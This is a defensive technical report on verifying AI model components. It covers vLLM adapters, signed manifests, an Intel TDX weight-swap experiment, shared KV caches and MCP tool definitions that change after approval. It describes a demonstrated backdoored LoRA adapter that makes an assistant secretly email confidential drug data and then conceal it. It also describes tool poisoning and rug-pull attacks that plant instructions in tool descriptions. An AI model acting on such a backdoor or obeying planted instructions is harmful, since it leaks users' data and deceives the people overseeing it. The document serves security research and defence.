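The operator can also cover the model by downloading it in advance, reviewing its files and putting them on a read-only disk protected by dm-verity. If the launch digest includes the disk's root hash, a client can check the model's code and configuration along with the server. Whether this helps depends on where the malicious code is.

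| Location of the malicious code | Effect of a measured, read-only model directory |
|---|---|
| Somebody adds it to the directory after the review | The kernel rejects the altered data |
| It was already there when the operator measured the directory | vLLM can still run it, but the digest identifies the files for an auditor |
| The configuration points to another repository | vLLM can still fetch and run it, and the directory's hash stays the same |
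| It is in a writable cache outside the directory | vLLM can still load it, and the directory's hash stays the same |

The directory would therefore have helped with all three vLLM flaws if an attacker had altered the model's own files after the review. It would also have closed the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because the files could not have changed between the check and their use. To stop the second-repository attack, the operator would also have needed to block network access. A careful reviewer might have noticed the reference to another repository, but could not have known what code that repository would contain when the server started.

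Caches need separate protection. vLLM's *Security* warns that vLLM loads cached files, including files in formats that can run code, without cryptographic checks. An operator can start each CVM with empty caches that only the server can write to, or include prepared caches in the measured image. Empty caches are simpler to verify, but the server may take longer to start because it must recompile parts of the model.

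The trust_remote_code setting also does not control plugins, because they are Python packages installed alongside vLLM. By default, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds, but it loads plugins that add web addresses to the server only if the operator names them. The operator can restrict vLLM to a list of plugin names, but a name does not identify a package's contents, so the packages should also be on a measured, read-only disk.

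## Adapters added to a running model server

An adapter is a small file of numbers that vLLM can load while the server is running. The vLLM flaws in the previous section all let code from a model repository run, but an adapter can be harmful without containing any code, because it can change what a model does with a user's data.

### How a small file changes a large model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and the model repeatedly multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves W alone and adds a correction:

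output = Wx + (α/r)BAx

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to a full-length output. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training adjusts A and B.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. With r = 16, A and B have 65,536 parameters each, so the adapter has 131,072 for this matrix, about 0.8% of the original number. Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. They estimated that 100 customised versions would need about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. A hosting company therefore has a strong reason to keep one base model in memory and load each customer's adapter when needed.

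A correction this small can still affect only some inputs. Suppose W leaves a two-number input unchanged, while the adapter adds twice the second number to the first. The input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) with or without the adapter, but (1, 3) gives (7, 3) instead of (1, 3). If the second number indicated that a message was about a certain topic, the adapter would affect only messages on that topic. Real models spread such information over many numbers and layers, but an adapter can likewise leave most answers almost unchanged.

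Loading an adapter doesn't change the base model's file, so the file still matches its published hash. The server can compute the adapter's correction separately for each request or add it to the base weights W in memory. If it adds the correction to W, the weights in use no longer match the file, and checking the file's hash won't detect the difference.

The value of α is in the adapter's configuration file. Doubling it doubles the correction without changing the adapter's weights, so anyone who checks an adapter has to hash the configuration as well.

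### How vLLM accepts adapters

An operator can list adapters when starting the server. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* shows an option that takes a name and a path for each one, where the path can be a local folder or a Hugging Face repository. The option does not take a hash, so vLLM loads whatever files it finds at that path.

An administrator can also add an adapter to a running server by sending its name and path to a web interface. This works only if the operator has enabled adapters and set the environment variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to True. vLLM warns against using this feature in production except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment". The same interface can replace an adapter's weights and keep its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions, but it means two requests for the same adapter name may use different weights.

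With the same setting on, the operator can install resolver plugins, which look for an adapter when a request names one that the server has not loaded. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes a plugin that searches a local folder and loads the adapter if its configuration file identifies it as a LoRA adapter for the right base model. Because that file is part of the adapter being checked, the check can catch mistakes but not tampering.

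Another resolver downloads adapters from Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed. According to vLLM's source code, it does not specify a fixed revision, so it gets the current version. It also logs a warning that remote downloads are not secure. With either resolver, an ordinary user's request can make the server load new weights without an administrator's involvement.

vLLM is not unusual in offering this. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes similar run-time loading in Dynamo, its own serving software, from a disk, cloud storage or Hugging Face.

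The table shows what a launch measurement covers if the measured image includes the server's start-up command and settings.

| How the adapter arrives | What the launch measurement covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| At start-up, from the measured image | Server, settings and adapter files | Later replacements, if run-time loading is on |
| At start-up, from outside the image | Server, settings, adapter's name and path | Adapter's contents |
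| Through the run-time interface | Server and the setting that permits loading | Which adapters arrive, and when |
| Through the local resolver | Server, settings and the folder's path | Folder's contents |
| Through the Hugging Face resolver | Server, settings and the list of repositories | Revision and contents of each adapter |

An operator could cover the local folder by putting it on a measured, read-only disk. But if the host supplies the environment variables, as it did for WhatsApp's machines, the measurement may not cover the setting that permits run-time loading.

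A measured image with the setting off gives a verifier evidence that, unless vLLM has a bug, neither the run-time interface nor a resolver can add an adapter to that machine. However, vLLM's security guide lists another interface that updates the base model's weights, which the server's API key does not protect. The guide recommends placing the server behind a proxy that passes on only approved types of request.

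The server's list of models gives clients an adapter's name and location, and sometimes its base model, but no hash. An operator can also make vLLM apply an adapter automatically, for example to every request that contains audio, so a client may be using one without asking for it.

### A backdoored adapter

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026), of the security company Origin, demonstrated one in an adapter for a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Kaplan trained the adapter on about 200 synthetic examples.

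The model acted as an assistant to a fictional pharmaceutical researcher and had tools to search, save notes and send email, though the email tool was a stand-in that sent nothing. It handled ordinary questions normally, but when a message appeared to contain confidential drug data, it called the email tool to send the data to an outside address. It then gave the researcher a helpful answer that did not mention the email. The model had learned the address from the adapter's training, and the researcher had never typed it.

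Red Hat reproduced the demonstration on vLLM 0.25.1 in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026). Its adapter was 35 MB, and 130 of the 270 training examples contained the harmful behaviour. The base model behaved normally on all four prompts that Red Hat reported. With the adapter loaded, the model tried to send the data out on both prompts that contained confidential information. It behaved normally on the other two, including a request to email a colleague.

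These results show that the backdoor can work, but not how reliably. Kaplan gave no success rate and warned that results from such a weak model would vary. Red Hat's two successes in two attempts are little evidence of reliability, because a backdoor that worked only half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond one small model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to put a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier did not reduce its accuracy on clean inputs.

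Red Hat loaded its adapter through the run-time interface and removed it after the test. If the server had run in a CVM, a client would have received the same launch digest before, during and after the attack. Red Hat says the attack leaves no lasting trace on the server, but vLLM still has to read the adapter file. An IMA policy that measured ordinary file reads would probably have logged that file, but a policy that measured only programs would not have.

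The adapter also depended on the tools around the model, because it contained no code and could not open a network connection by itself. If the program running the assistant had asked the researcher to approve emails to new addresses, or had blocked them, the data would have stayed inside the company even though the model tried to send it.

Origin and Red Hat both sell products that address the problem. Origin's product monitors what agents do on a user's computer, and Red Hat recommends its own tools for blocking unsafe server settings and unexpected network traffic. Some of Red Hat's best advice is to leave run-time loading off, load approved adapters at start-up and limit who can reach the server, which requires no special product. Red Hat also recommends identifying each adapter by its digest, but vLLM's start-up option doesn't accept one, so the operator needs another program to check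 the digest.

### Scanning an adapter's weights

Red Hat argues that nobody can scan an adapter file for a backdoor like this one, because the trigger is a topic and the file contains no suspicious word or code to search for. Adapters are also meant to change the model, so a difference from the base model is not suspicious in itself.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a method for detecting poisoned adapters from statistics of their weights, without running the model. In a test on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one 3-billion-parameter model, the method reached 97% accuracy with a false-alarm rate below 2%. Such a scan could be a useful first filter for a site that hosts thousands of adapters.

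A method that detects poisoned adapters from their statistics with a 2% false-alarm rate would be a poor basis for accepting an adapter. If one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, the method would produce about 20 false alarms for each poisoned adapter. The test of the method also does not establish how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it and trained an adapter to have normal statistics. An operator therefore also needs to know who made the adapter and whether anyone has changed it since.

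### What a signed manifest contains

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), a signing program hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. It stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.

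An adapter is also a folder of files, so the same format can cover it. Its manifest would list at least the weights and the configuration file that contains α. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why one signature over the complete list is better than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, somebody could combine files from different releases, and each file would still pass verification. For an adapter, they could pair genuine weights with the α from another release.

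An adapter's maker can sign it with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as a GitHub account, and records the signing in a public transparency log. The maker can watch the log for signatures others have made in its name.

To verify a signed adapter, the operator's software does the following, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes for models:

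1. It checks that the signature is valid and comes from an identity the operator accepts.
2. It hashes the files in the folder again.
3. It compares these hashes with the signed manifest and rejects the folder if they differ.

In Red Hat's example, verification succeeded for a signed model and failed after somebody deleted its configuration file. A hash comparison also catches errors that a pinned revision can miss. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-47155, in which a server with a pinned revision could still load some of a model's files from the default revision. Checking the files vLLM loads against the manifest would reveal any that differed.

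A signature can also cover statements about a component's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its other properties. An adapter's maker could sign a statement that these are the released files, that it trained the adapter on a named dataset, or that the adapter reached a certain test score. The signature establishes who made each statement, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it.

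Signing models is already practical at scale. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, vLLM's documentation does not describe a signature check on any of its adapter load paths, so a signed adapter is no safer than an unsigned one unless the operator adds the check.

### A gate before deployment

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an "attestation-aware promotion gate" to make such checks compulsory. The gate checks each model, adapter, dataset or software package before it enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. "Attestation" here means a signed claim about a component, not a hardware report about a running machine.

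Each component comes with two sets of claims. The training claims identify the data, code, software environment and settings used to produce it. The release claims give its digest and file format, declare any embedded code, summarise scans and tests, and list the permissions it needs, such as network access. The training claims are signed and tied to the component's digest, so nobody can attach one adapter's good record to another.

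The gate first checks the format and enforces safe loading, for example by refusing pickle files. It verifies any signatures and provenance, then scans the component without running it. An organisation that already has sandbox monitoring tools can also feed their results into the gate. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a model from a public site that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a safe format or evidence of the model's origin. If a sandbox test shows the model starting unexpected programs or contacting the network, the gate blocks it.

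Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence because many harmless components have no signature, and blocking them all would make the gate unusable. Allowing every unsigned component would defeat the gate's purpose. But each quarantined component has to be reviewed, and an organisation that tries many public adapters could soon have more than its staff can handle.

The four-page paper contains a plan for evaluating the gate but no results, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Tan and colleagues intend to test it with compromised software packages, malicious models and backdoored models, and to measure delays, false alarms and the work that quarantine creates. They plan to report coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. High coverage would not necessarily mean that the gate stopped the attacks, because a policy that quarantined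 every unsigned component would be triggered often, including by harmless components.

The table applies the proposed gate to four versions of the pharmaceutical adapter. The decisions are inferences from the design, since nobody has reported such a test.

| Version of the adapter | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, from an unknown maker | Quarantine | The gate has too little evidence |
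| Signed by an accepted maker, then altered | Block or quarantine | The files no longer match the signed digest |
| Harmful when the accepted maker signed it | Allow, unless a test triggers the backdoor | The signature, format and scan all pass |
| Replaced after the gate approved it | No new decision | The gate does not examine the replacement |

An adapter loaded through vLLM's run-time interface could bypass the gate if the gate checks only what the organisation's deployment process delivers. To prevent this, the operator would have to turn off run-time loading or put the same check inside the server.

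### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed adapter can still be harmful. Its maker may have signed it knowing it was harmful, trained it on data that an attacker had altered, or included somebody else's backdoor by accident. *LoRATK* found that an attacker could train a backdoored adapter once and merge it with several useful adapters without further training. The merged adapters kept both the useful abilities and the backdoor. A developer who combined a poisoned adapter with a good one could therefore sign the result in good faith, and every later check of the signature would succeed.

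Signing still helps after somebody discovers a backdoor. The operator can identify the exact files and their signer, find the servers that use them and stop accepting that signer's work. A record of the adapters that went into a merged adapter would also help trace the backdoor to its source. Before anyone discovers the backdoor, the operator has to rely on testing and on limits on what the model's tools can do. Testing is difficult because the evaluators may not think to try the trigger, but the tool limits work even if nobody knows the trigger.

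A valid signature also does not ensure that the server loads the same files that passed the check, because someone can change a signed adapter on disk between the check and the load (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap). CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it from disk into memory, which shortens the gap but does not close it. The experiment in the next section measures what happens when someone swaps files during this gap.

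A server could close the gap by verifying a copy of the adapter in protected memory and then loading that same copy. In a CVM, it could also extend a run-time register with the adapter's digest before using the adapter. Even if an attacker later removed the adapter, the register would show that the server had loaded it.

However, a client could not tell from the register which adapter was used for its request, because the register covers everything the machine has loaded since it started and vLLM can serve requests for several adapters at the same time. To identify the adapter, the attested server would have to include its digest in each response and sign it with a key tied to the machine's quote. Alternatively, the operator could merge one adapter into the base model in advance, measure the resulting weights and turn off adapter loading. The client would then know which weights the server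 was using, but the operator would need a full copy of the model for each customer, which LoRA was designed to avoid.

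## An Intel TDX experiment on whether the verified files are the ones used

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, replaced a base model's weights on a cloud machine after the server had checked them, and compared two ways of loading the weights. The test was part of a larger system that protects a client's input and an adapter owner's weights on a machine that neither controls.

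### Two secrets on somebody else's machine

A cloud operator runs the machine. The client wants an answer from the model without showing the operator the input, and the adapter's owner wants clients to use the adapter without anyone copying it. The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, is public, so nobody needs to hide it, but the client and the owner both have to approve the version the service uses.

The adapter extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. If a user asks for two nights and later changes this to three, the model should return the corrected number in a fixed format. On a GPU, the base model with the adapter got every detail right in 62% of 400 test dialogues. Without the adapter but with three worked examples in its prompt, it did so in only 14.25%, so the owner has a reason to protect the adapter.

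The adapter reaches the machine as an encrypted package. Its owner holds the decryption key, and the client holds the input. Each verifies the machine separately before sending its secret, so neither has to rely on the other's check.

### What goes into the quote

Each party opens its own encrypted connection to the service and sends a random 32-byte challenge. The service combines the challenge with six other items and hashes the result:

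c = Canon(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

d = SHA-512(c)

Canon writes the items in one fixed format, so that both sides hash exactly the same bytes.

| Item | Meaning | What the item prevents |
|---|---|---|
| p | Identifier of the protocol | Reuse of evidence from another protocol |
| n | The party's challenge | Reuse of an old quote |
| K | Public key of the service on this connection | Use of the quote by a machine with another key |
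| s | Session identifier | Reuse in another session |
| ρ | Role, either client or owner | Use of the client's evidence for the owner, or the reverse |
| w | Name of the workload | Confusion with another service |
| H(L) | Hash of the boot log | Replacement of the log |

The digest d is 64 bytes long, exactly the size of the field that a TDX guest can fill in its quote.

Before releasing a secret, each party checks that:

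1. the quote's signature is genuine
2. its own policy allows the state of the platform's firmware
3. the boot measurements and log match an approved image
4. the digest in the quote matches the one it calculates from its own challenge, session and role and the key on its connection.

If all four checks pass, the owner sends the decryption key or the client sends the input. The service also checks the parties by having each sign d with its own credential, which stops a client from supplying an adapter key. Once the model is ready, the service refuses any further key, so nobody can replace the adapter by sending another one.

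The verifier uses the workload's name only to choose which policy to apply, since a tampered program can report any name. Li and colleagues tested this with a modified program that kept the old name, and in another boot they changed the boot parameters. The measurement check rejected both machines before either party had sent its secret, and it accepted all three unmodified boots. Two tampered boots are a small sample, but the outcome hardly depends on chance because any change to the image changes its hash.

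Tying a quote to a key works only while the private key stays inside the protected machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that, in some earlier designs, attackers who steal a reusable credential can relay connections or substitute another machine. Its system, TLSLatch, attests the key material the server is using for the current connection. The quote in Li and colleagues' system covers the key in the service's certificate, so theft of that key could be more serious than in TLSLatch.

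### Checking a file and then opening it again

Once the parties have accepted the program, it must load the right model. A manifest in the approved image lists the model's files and their hashes. Li and colleagues wrote two loaders that make the same checks against this manifest but pass different things to OpenVINO, the library that runs the model.

| Step | Direct loader | Path loader |
|---|---|---|
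| 1 | Reads the file into memory | Reads the file into memory |
| 2 | Compares its hash with the approved one | Compares its hash with the approved one |
| 3 | Passes the same bytes to the library | Passes the file's path to the library |
| 4 | The library builds the model from those bytes | The library opens the path and reads the file again |

For the check to be meaningful, two conditions have to hold, where b stands for the bytes of a file:

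H(b verified) = approved hash

b used = b verified

The direct loader ensures that the verified bytes had the approved hash and that those bytes are the ones used. The path loader ensures only the first. It reads the file to check it, and the library then reads the file again, so the library could get different bytes if someone changed the file in between. The path and the record of a successful check would still look normal.

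Direct loading requires a library that accepts a model from memory. OpenVINO has a function for this, meant for programs that decrypt a model and do not want to write the decrypted version to disk. According to its documentation, however, OpenVINO cannot read external weights from memory for ONNX models. Li and colleagues' loader hashes the weights again after converting them into the library's data structure, in case the conversion altered them.

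The same question arises when the machine boots. The bootloader, GRUB, measures the initial RAM disk, which holds the initial file system. If GRUB measured one copy and gave the kernel another, the measurement would not show what the kernel used. Li and colleagues read the relevant part of GRUB's source code and confirmed that it gives the kernel the same contents it measured.

### Replacing the weights before and after the check

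For the main test, Li and colleagues put the model's files in a writable directory. They then replaced the base model's weights at a chosen moment and compared the answers with the original ones. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with a read-only image.

| Condition | Direct loader | Path loader |
|---|---|---|
| Writable directory, no replacement | Same answers as the path loader in 180 of 180 pairs | Same answers as the direct loader |
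| Replacement before the check | Refused to load | Refused to load |
| Replacement after the check | All 180 answers kept their original result | All 180 answers changed |
| Read-only image | Same answers as the path loader in 144 of 144 pairs | Same answers as the direct loader |

The path loader's hash comparison detected the wrong file whenever the replacement happened before the check. It failed only when the file changed after the check. The 2020 attack on Linux's IMA was similar, in that a disk supplied a genuine program for the hash and an altered one afterwards, but here the second read came from the inference library.

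The 180 answers came from 12 groups of processes, and a process that has loaded the wrong weights uses them for every answer, so the answers are not independent trials. This matters little for the conclusion, which follows from how the loaders work. However, the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could replace the files, because Li and colleagues controlled the timing. An attacker would need write access to the directory and would have to act between the two reads.

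They also replaced the base model, not the adapter. The service decrypts the adapter in memory and builds its matrices from there, so there is no readable adapter file to replace. But vLLM loads adapters from a path. If an operator verifies an adapter with a separate program and then gives vLLM the path, this setup has the same weakness as the path loader.

### Why a read-only image also works

With the read-only image, the path loader still read each file twice but got the same bytes both times. All 24 attempts to write to the files from the service's user account failed. The gap between checking and using a file is therefore dangerous only if somebody can change the file in that time.

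If the model is part of a measured, read-only image, an ordinary library that loads files by path is good enough. If the server downloads models or adapters after it starts, their directory has to be writable at some point, so direct loading is safer. An operator could also make the directory read-only before checking and loading the files.

A directory that is read-only for the service may still be writable by someone else. The 24 attempts came from an account with few privileges, so they do not show what an attacker with full control of the guest could do. The host may also be able to change the files, because it usually controls the guest's disk. Li and colleagues avoid this by putting the whole file system inside the initial RAM disk, which the bootloader copies into protected memory. The host then has no disk copy that it could usefully alter.

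That solution suits a small model. The image for the overhead tests was about 649 MiB, and the base model's files are about 393 MiB. A model of several hundred gigabytes would be awkward to keep in a RAM disk, so its operator would more likely use a disk protected by dm-verity. Direct loading can also get harder as models grow, because the server needs enough memory to hold the file's bytes while it builds the model.

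### Whether the adapter changes the answers

Even if the server loads the correct adapter, it may not apply it properly. The LoRA correction is multiplied by a scale, α/r. If a server set this scale to zero, the genuine adapter would be in memory, but a client who had paid for the specialised model would get answers from the base model.

The adapter in the experiment corrects seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. Each correction needs two small matrices, so the adapter has 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 of them. With r = 16 and α = 32, the normal scale is α/r = 2. Li and colleagues compared this setting with two others on 48 requests, running each request in three separate processes, for 144 comparisons.

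| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Adapter enabled and adapter disabled | Different in all 144 |
| Adapter enabled and adapter at zero scale | Different in all 144 |
| Adapter disabled and adapter at zero scale | Identical in all 144 |

The last comparison matters most for attestation because a server that had loaded the genuine adapter at zero scale gave exactly the same answers as a server with no adapter. A client could not have known from a hash of the adapter file which answers to expect. To prevent this, the finished service fixes the scale in its code and offers no way to change it or turn the adapter off. The test versions that allowed such changes had different measurements, so a client that accepts only the finished service's measurement would reject them.

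Different answers show that some adapter is having an effect, but another adapter would probably have changed the answers too. The service still needs the hash to identify the right one.

The service also checks the adapter's structure, including the names, shapes and types of its matrices, its rank and its scale. Li and colleagues altered these properties in 36 ways, and the check rejected every one. They did this inside a process that had already loaded the model, so this tested one component, not the whole route from the owner to the model. The service can check the structure only after the owner has released the key, because it has to decrypt the adapter first. A backdoored adapter like Kaplan's could pass, since its matrices can have normal shapes.

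### What the protection costs

Li and colleagues timed the protected service over 12 separate boots, comparing requests sent through it with direct calls to the model inside the same TDX machine.

| Ratio | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request, service to direct call | 1.0094 | 1.0064 to 1.0126 |
| Loading time, direct loader to path loader | 1.0806 | 0.9011 to 1.2951 |

The service added about 0.94% to the average request time of roughly 1.4 seconds. Most of the extra time went on communication and scheduling, so the overhead was 2.22% for the shortest type of request but only 0.48% for the longest. In a separate comparison on the 400 dialogues, the service and the direct call produced identical text every time.

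These ratios leave out the overhead of TDX itself, because both sides of the comparison ran inside TDX. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. That figure comes from different hardware, so adding it to the 0.94% would not give a reliable total.

The loading result is inconclusive because the interval includes 1. The data are compatible with the direct loader being anywhere from about 10% faster to 30% slower. The direct loader typically took 6.2 seconds and the path loader 5.6 seconds. For a server that loads one model and then runs for weeks, an extra half second of loading to remove the gap is trivial.

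### Limits of the experiment

The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, stores its weights in a compressed 4-bit form and runs on a processor with no GPU. Larger models normally run on GPUs, so the server also has to move the weights into the GPU's memory. The weights could differ from the verified ones at that step, which the experiment does not test.

The machine's firmware was also out of date. Li and colleagues checked six quotes against a strict policy, and all six failed for this reason, so a client that required current firmware would never have sent its input. The successful runs used a more permissive policy written for the experiment. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, the status "OutOfDate" means that the platform's firmware or software lacks the latest security updates. Intel says customers may need to accept this status for a limited time because cloud providers take a while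 to update all their machines. It advises customers to check how old the platform's security level is and which known vulnerabilities affect it. One of its example policies allows seven months.

An outdated platform is a serious limitation for a service that handles real secrets. All four checks before release depend on the processor to isolate memory and sign accurate measurements, so a known firmware flaw could undermine the checks. The outdated platform does not affect the comparison of the two loaders, which would behave the same way on a fully updated machine.

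Secure Boot was also off, which is less worrying here because both parties compare the boot measurements with approved values. A machine with altered boot software would still start, but it would not receive their secrets.

### Serving a different adapter for each request

Li and colleagues' service holds one adapter until somebody restarts it. This keeps the proof simple, but customers with different adapters cannot share one base model. LoRATEE, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed for that situation and uses TEEs to serve private adapters for many tenants. Li and colleagues leave multi-tenant serving to future work, but suggest that each request should carry the adapter's identity, the client's permission to use it and the owner's conditions.

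*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents a system that hashes its base model and adapter once at start-up and uses that digest as evidence for every later answer. This is sound as long as the adapter stays the same. But the library in Li and colleagues' experiment can switch adapters between two calls without rebuilding the model, as OpenVINO's *LoRA Adapters* explains. After a switch, the start-up digest would identify the wrong adapter, so a quote taken when the client connects would no longer be enough. The client would need a signed digest with each response, as the previous section described.

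Permissions can also change. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) give each owner a separate TEE for its adapter. The TEE's quote includes the hash of a plan that names the owner, the base model and the clients allowed to use the adapter. The TEE updates the plan and issues a new quote when the owner adds a client. If the owner withdraws the adapter, the TEE erases it and issues a final quote with a marker confirming the erasure.

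This makes it clear who controls an adapter, but a client learns less than in Li and colleagues' system. The base model runs on a GPU that the operator controls, so the operator may be able to read the client's text. The operator's software also decides when to call the TEE and what to do with the result, so the quote does not show that the adapter affected the answer. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the plan does not list the adapter's hash, and an owner could apparently install a new version under the same plan. Requests took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as on an unprotected GPU.

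Switching adapters also creates a problem that neither loader could prevent. While a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results, known as the KV cache, that it needs to write the answer. Companies often save these in a store shared by several servers, so that another request with the same opening text can skip the calculation. The results depend on the adapter, but the store may identify them only by the text and a few details of the base model.

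*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two adapters that shared such a store. One was trained to label reviews as positive or negative, and the other to give the opposite label. When a server with the opposite adapter received results that the standard adapter had produced, its accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94% to 64%. No attacker was involved and no error appeared.

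Both servers in that test could have loaded exactly the bytes they had verified. The answer would still have depended on an adapter that the client had not chosen. To prevent this, Song and colleagues require the store's label for saved results, called the key, to differ whenever the results differ:

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

Here x is the text, and c₁ and c₂ are two configurations, such as two adapters. A second rule requires different keys for customers who are not allowed to share results. Without it, an attacker can time the service's responses to find out what somebody else has asked. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the attacker identified the right prompt from 100 possibilities 93% of the time.

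A newer version of the model server SGLang partly meets the first rule by including an adapter identifier in the key. The identifier is based on the adapter's name and path, and it distinguished the two review adapters. But when Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights at the same path, the identifier stayed the same, and the new adapter received the old one's results for the entire 5,376-token prompt. They fixed this in SGLang by calculating the identifier from the adapter's contents and relevant settings.

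Their version for vLLM uses only the adapter's name. Because vLLM's run-time interface can replace an adapter's weights without changing its name, old results could probably still be used with the new weights. An operator can avoid this by including the adapter's digest in its name, so that the name changes whenever the weights do.

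## Model Context Protocol tools whose definitions change after approval

An agent's tools can change while keeping the same name, as adapters can. A user approves a tool once, often by its name, and whoever runs the tool can later change its description or code. Even if the agent runs inside a CVM, the launch digest usually covers neither, because the description arrives after launch and the code often runs on another company's machine.

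### From connection to tool call

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, in late 2024. When the current version came out on 28 July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that sends email or searches a database. It can run on the user's own computer or remotely. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server. The model gets and uses a tool in these steps:

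1. The client contacts the server. It can first ask which versions and features the server supports, but since July 2026 it no longer needs an opening handshake.
2. The client sends a request called tools/list, and the server returns a definition of each tool.
3. The application puts the definitions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
4. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a tools/call request with the tool's name and the model's arguments.
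5. The server runs its program and returns a result, which the application usually adds to the context.

According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition contains a name and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. It can also contain a title, a description, icons, an output schema and annotations. Annotations describe the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

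The description can also contain instructions to the model, even ones that have nothing to do with the tool.

### What clients must do when the list changes

Most of the specification's rules on changed tools use "should", which allows exceptions, rather than "must", which is binding.

A server may change its tool list. If it has declared that it announces changes, it should send a notice when the list changes, but only to clients that have asked for one. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) makes asking optional. The notice does not include the new definitions. In the project's Python library, Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* summarises the notice as "this changed, refetch if you care".

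Clients can also keep a copy of the tool list. With each list, the server specifies how many milliseconds the client may treat its copy as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says that clients should fetch the list again once the copy is stale, and that a change notice makes it stale immediately. The time is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before it runs out.

Suppose that at 10:00 a client fetches a tool list that is fresh for five minutes, and the server changes a tool's description at 10:02. A client that subscribed to change notices can fetch the new list at once. Without a subscription, the client can keep using the old description until 10:05, even if the program behind the tool has already changed. In both cases, the model may be reading the new description a few minutes later without the user having seen it.

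The rules for tools, caching and subscriptions do not require the client to compare the new definition with the old one or to ask the user to approve it again. They do say that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. This safeguard is useful, but by the time the agent calls a tool, the model has already read the changed description.

Change notices help servers keep their clients up to date, but they do not protect against a malicious server, which can change a tool's definition without sending a notice.

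### A changed definition and a changed program

A client can detect changes to a tool's definition, such as an instruction added to its description, by hashing the definition when the user approves it and again whenever the client fetches the tool list. The hash doesn't cover the program that runs on the server, so the server's owner could alter that program to copy every email to another address without changing the definition or its hash.

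If the server runs on the user's computer, the client can also hash the installed package. This detects changes to the package, but an unchanged package can still present a different tool definition if it contains two descriptions and switches between them.

| What changes after approval | Hash of the definition | Hash of the installed package |
|---|---|---|
| The same local program starts returning another description | Differs | Matches |
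| A new release has altered code and the old description | Matches | Differs |
| A new release alters both | Differs | Differs |
| A remote server's owner alters its code | Matches | The client has no package to hash |

A client usually cannot hash a remote server's program because the code stays on the operator's machine and the client receives only responses to its requests. The client could ask the server for the hash, but it could not trust the answer without remote attestation.

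An altered program can also influence the model without changing the definition, by putting instructions in its results. The approved definition doesn't limit the text a tool can return.

### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security products for agents, named two attacks in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). In "tool poisoning", a tool's description contains instructions that the model receives but the user normally can't see. In a "rug pull", the server changes the description after the user has approved the tool.

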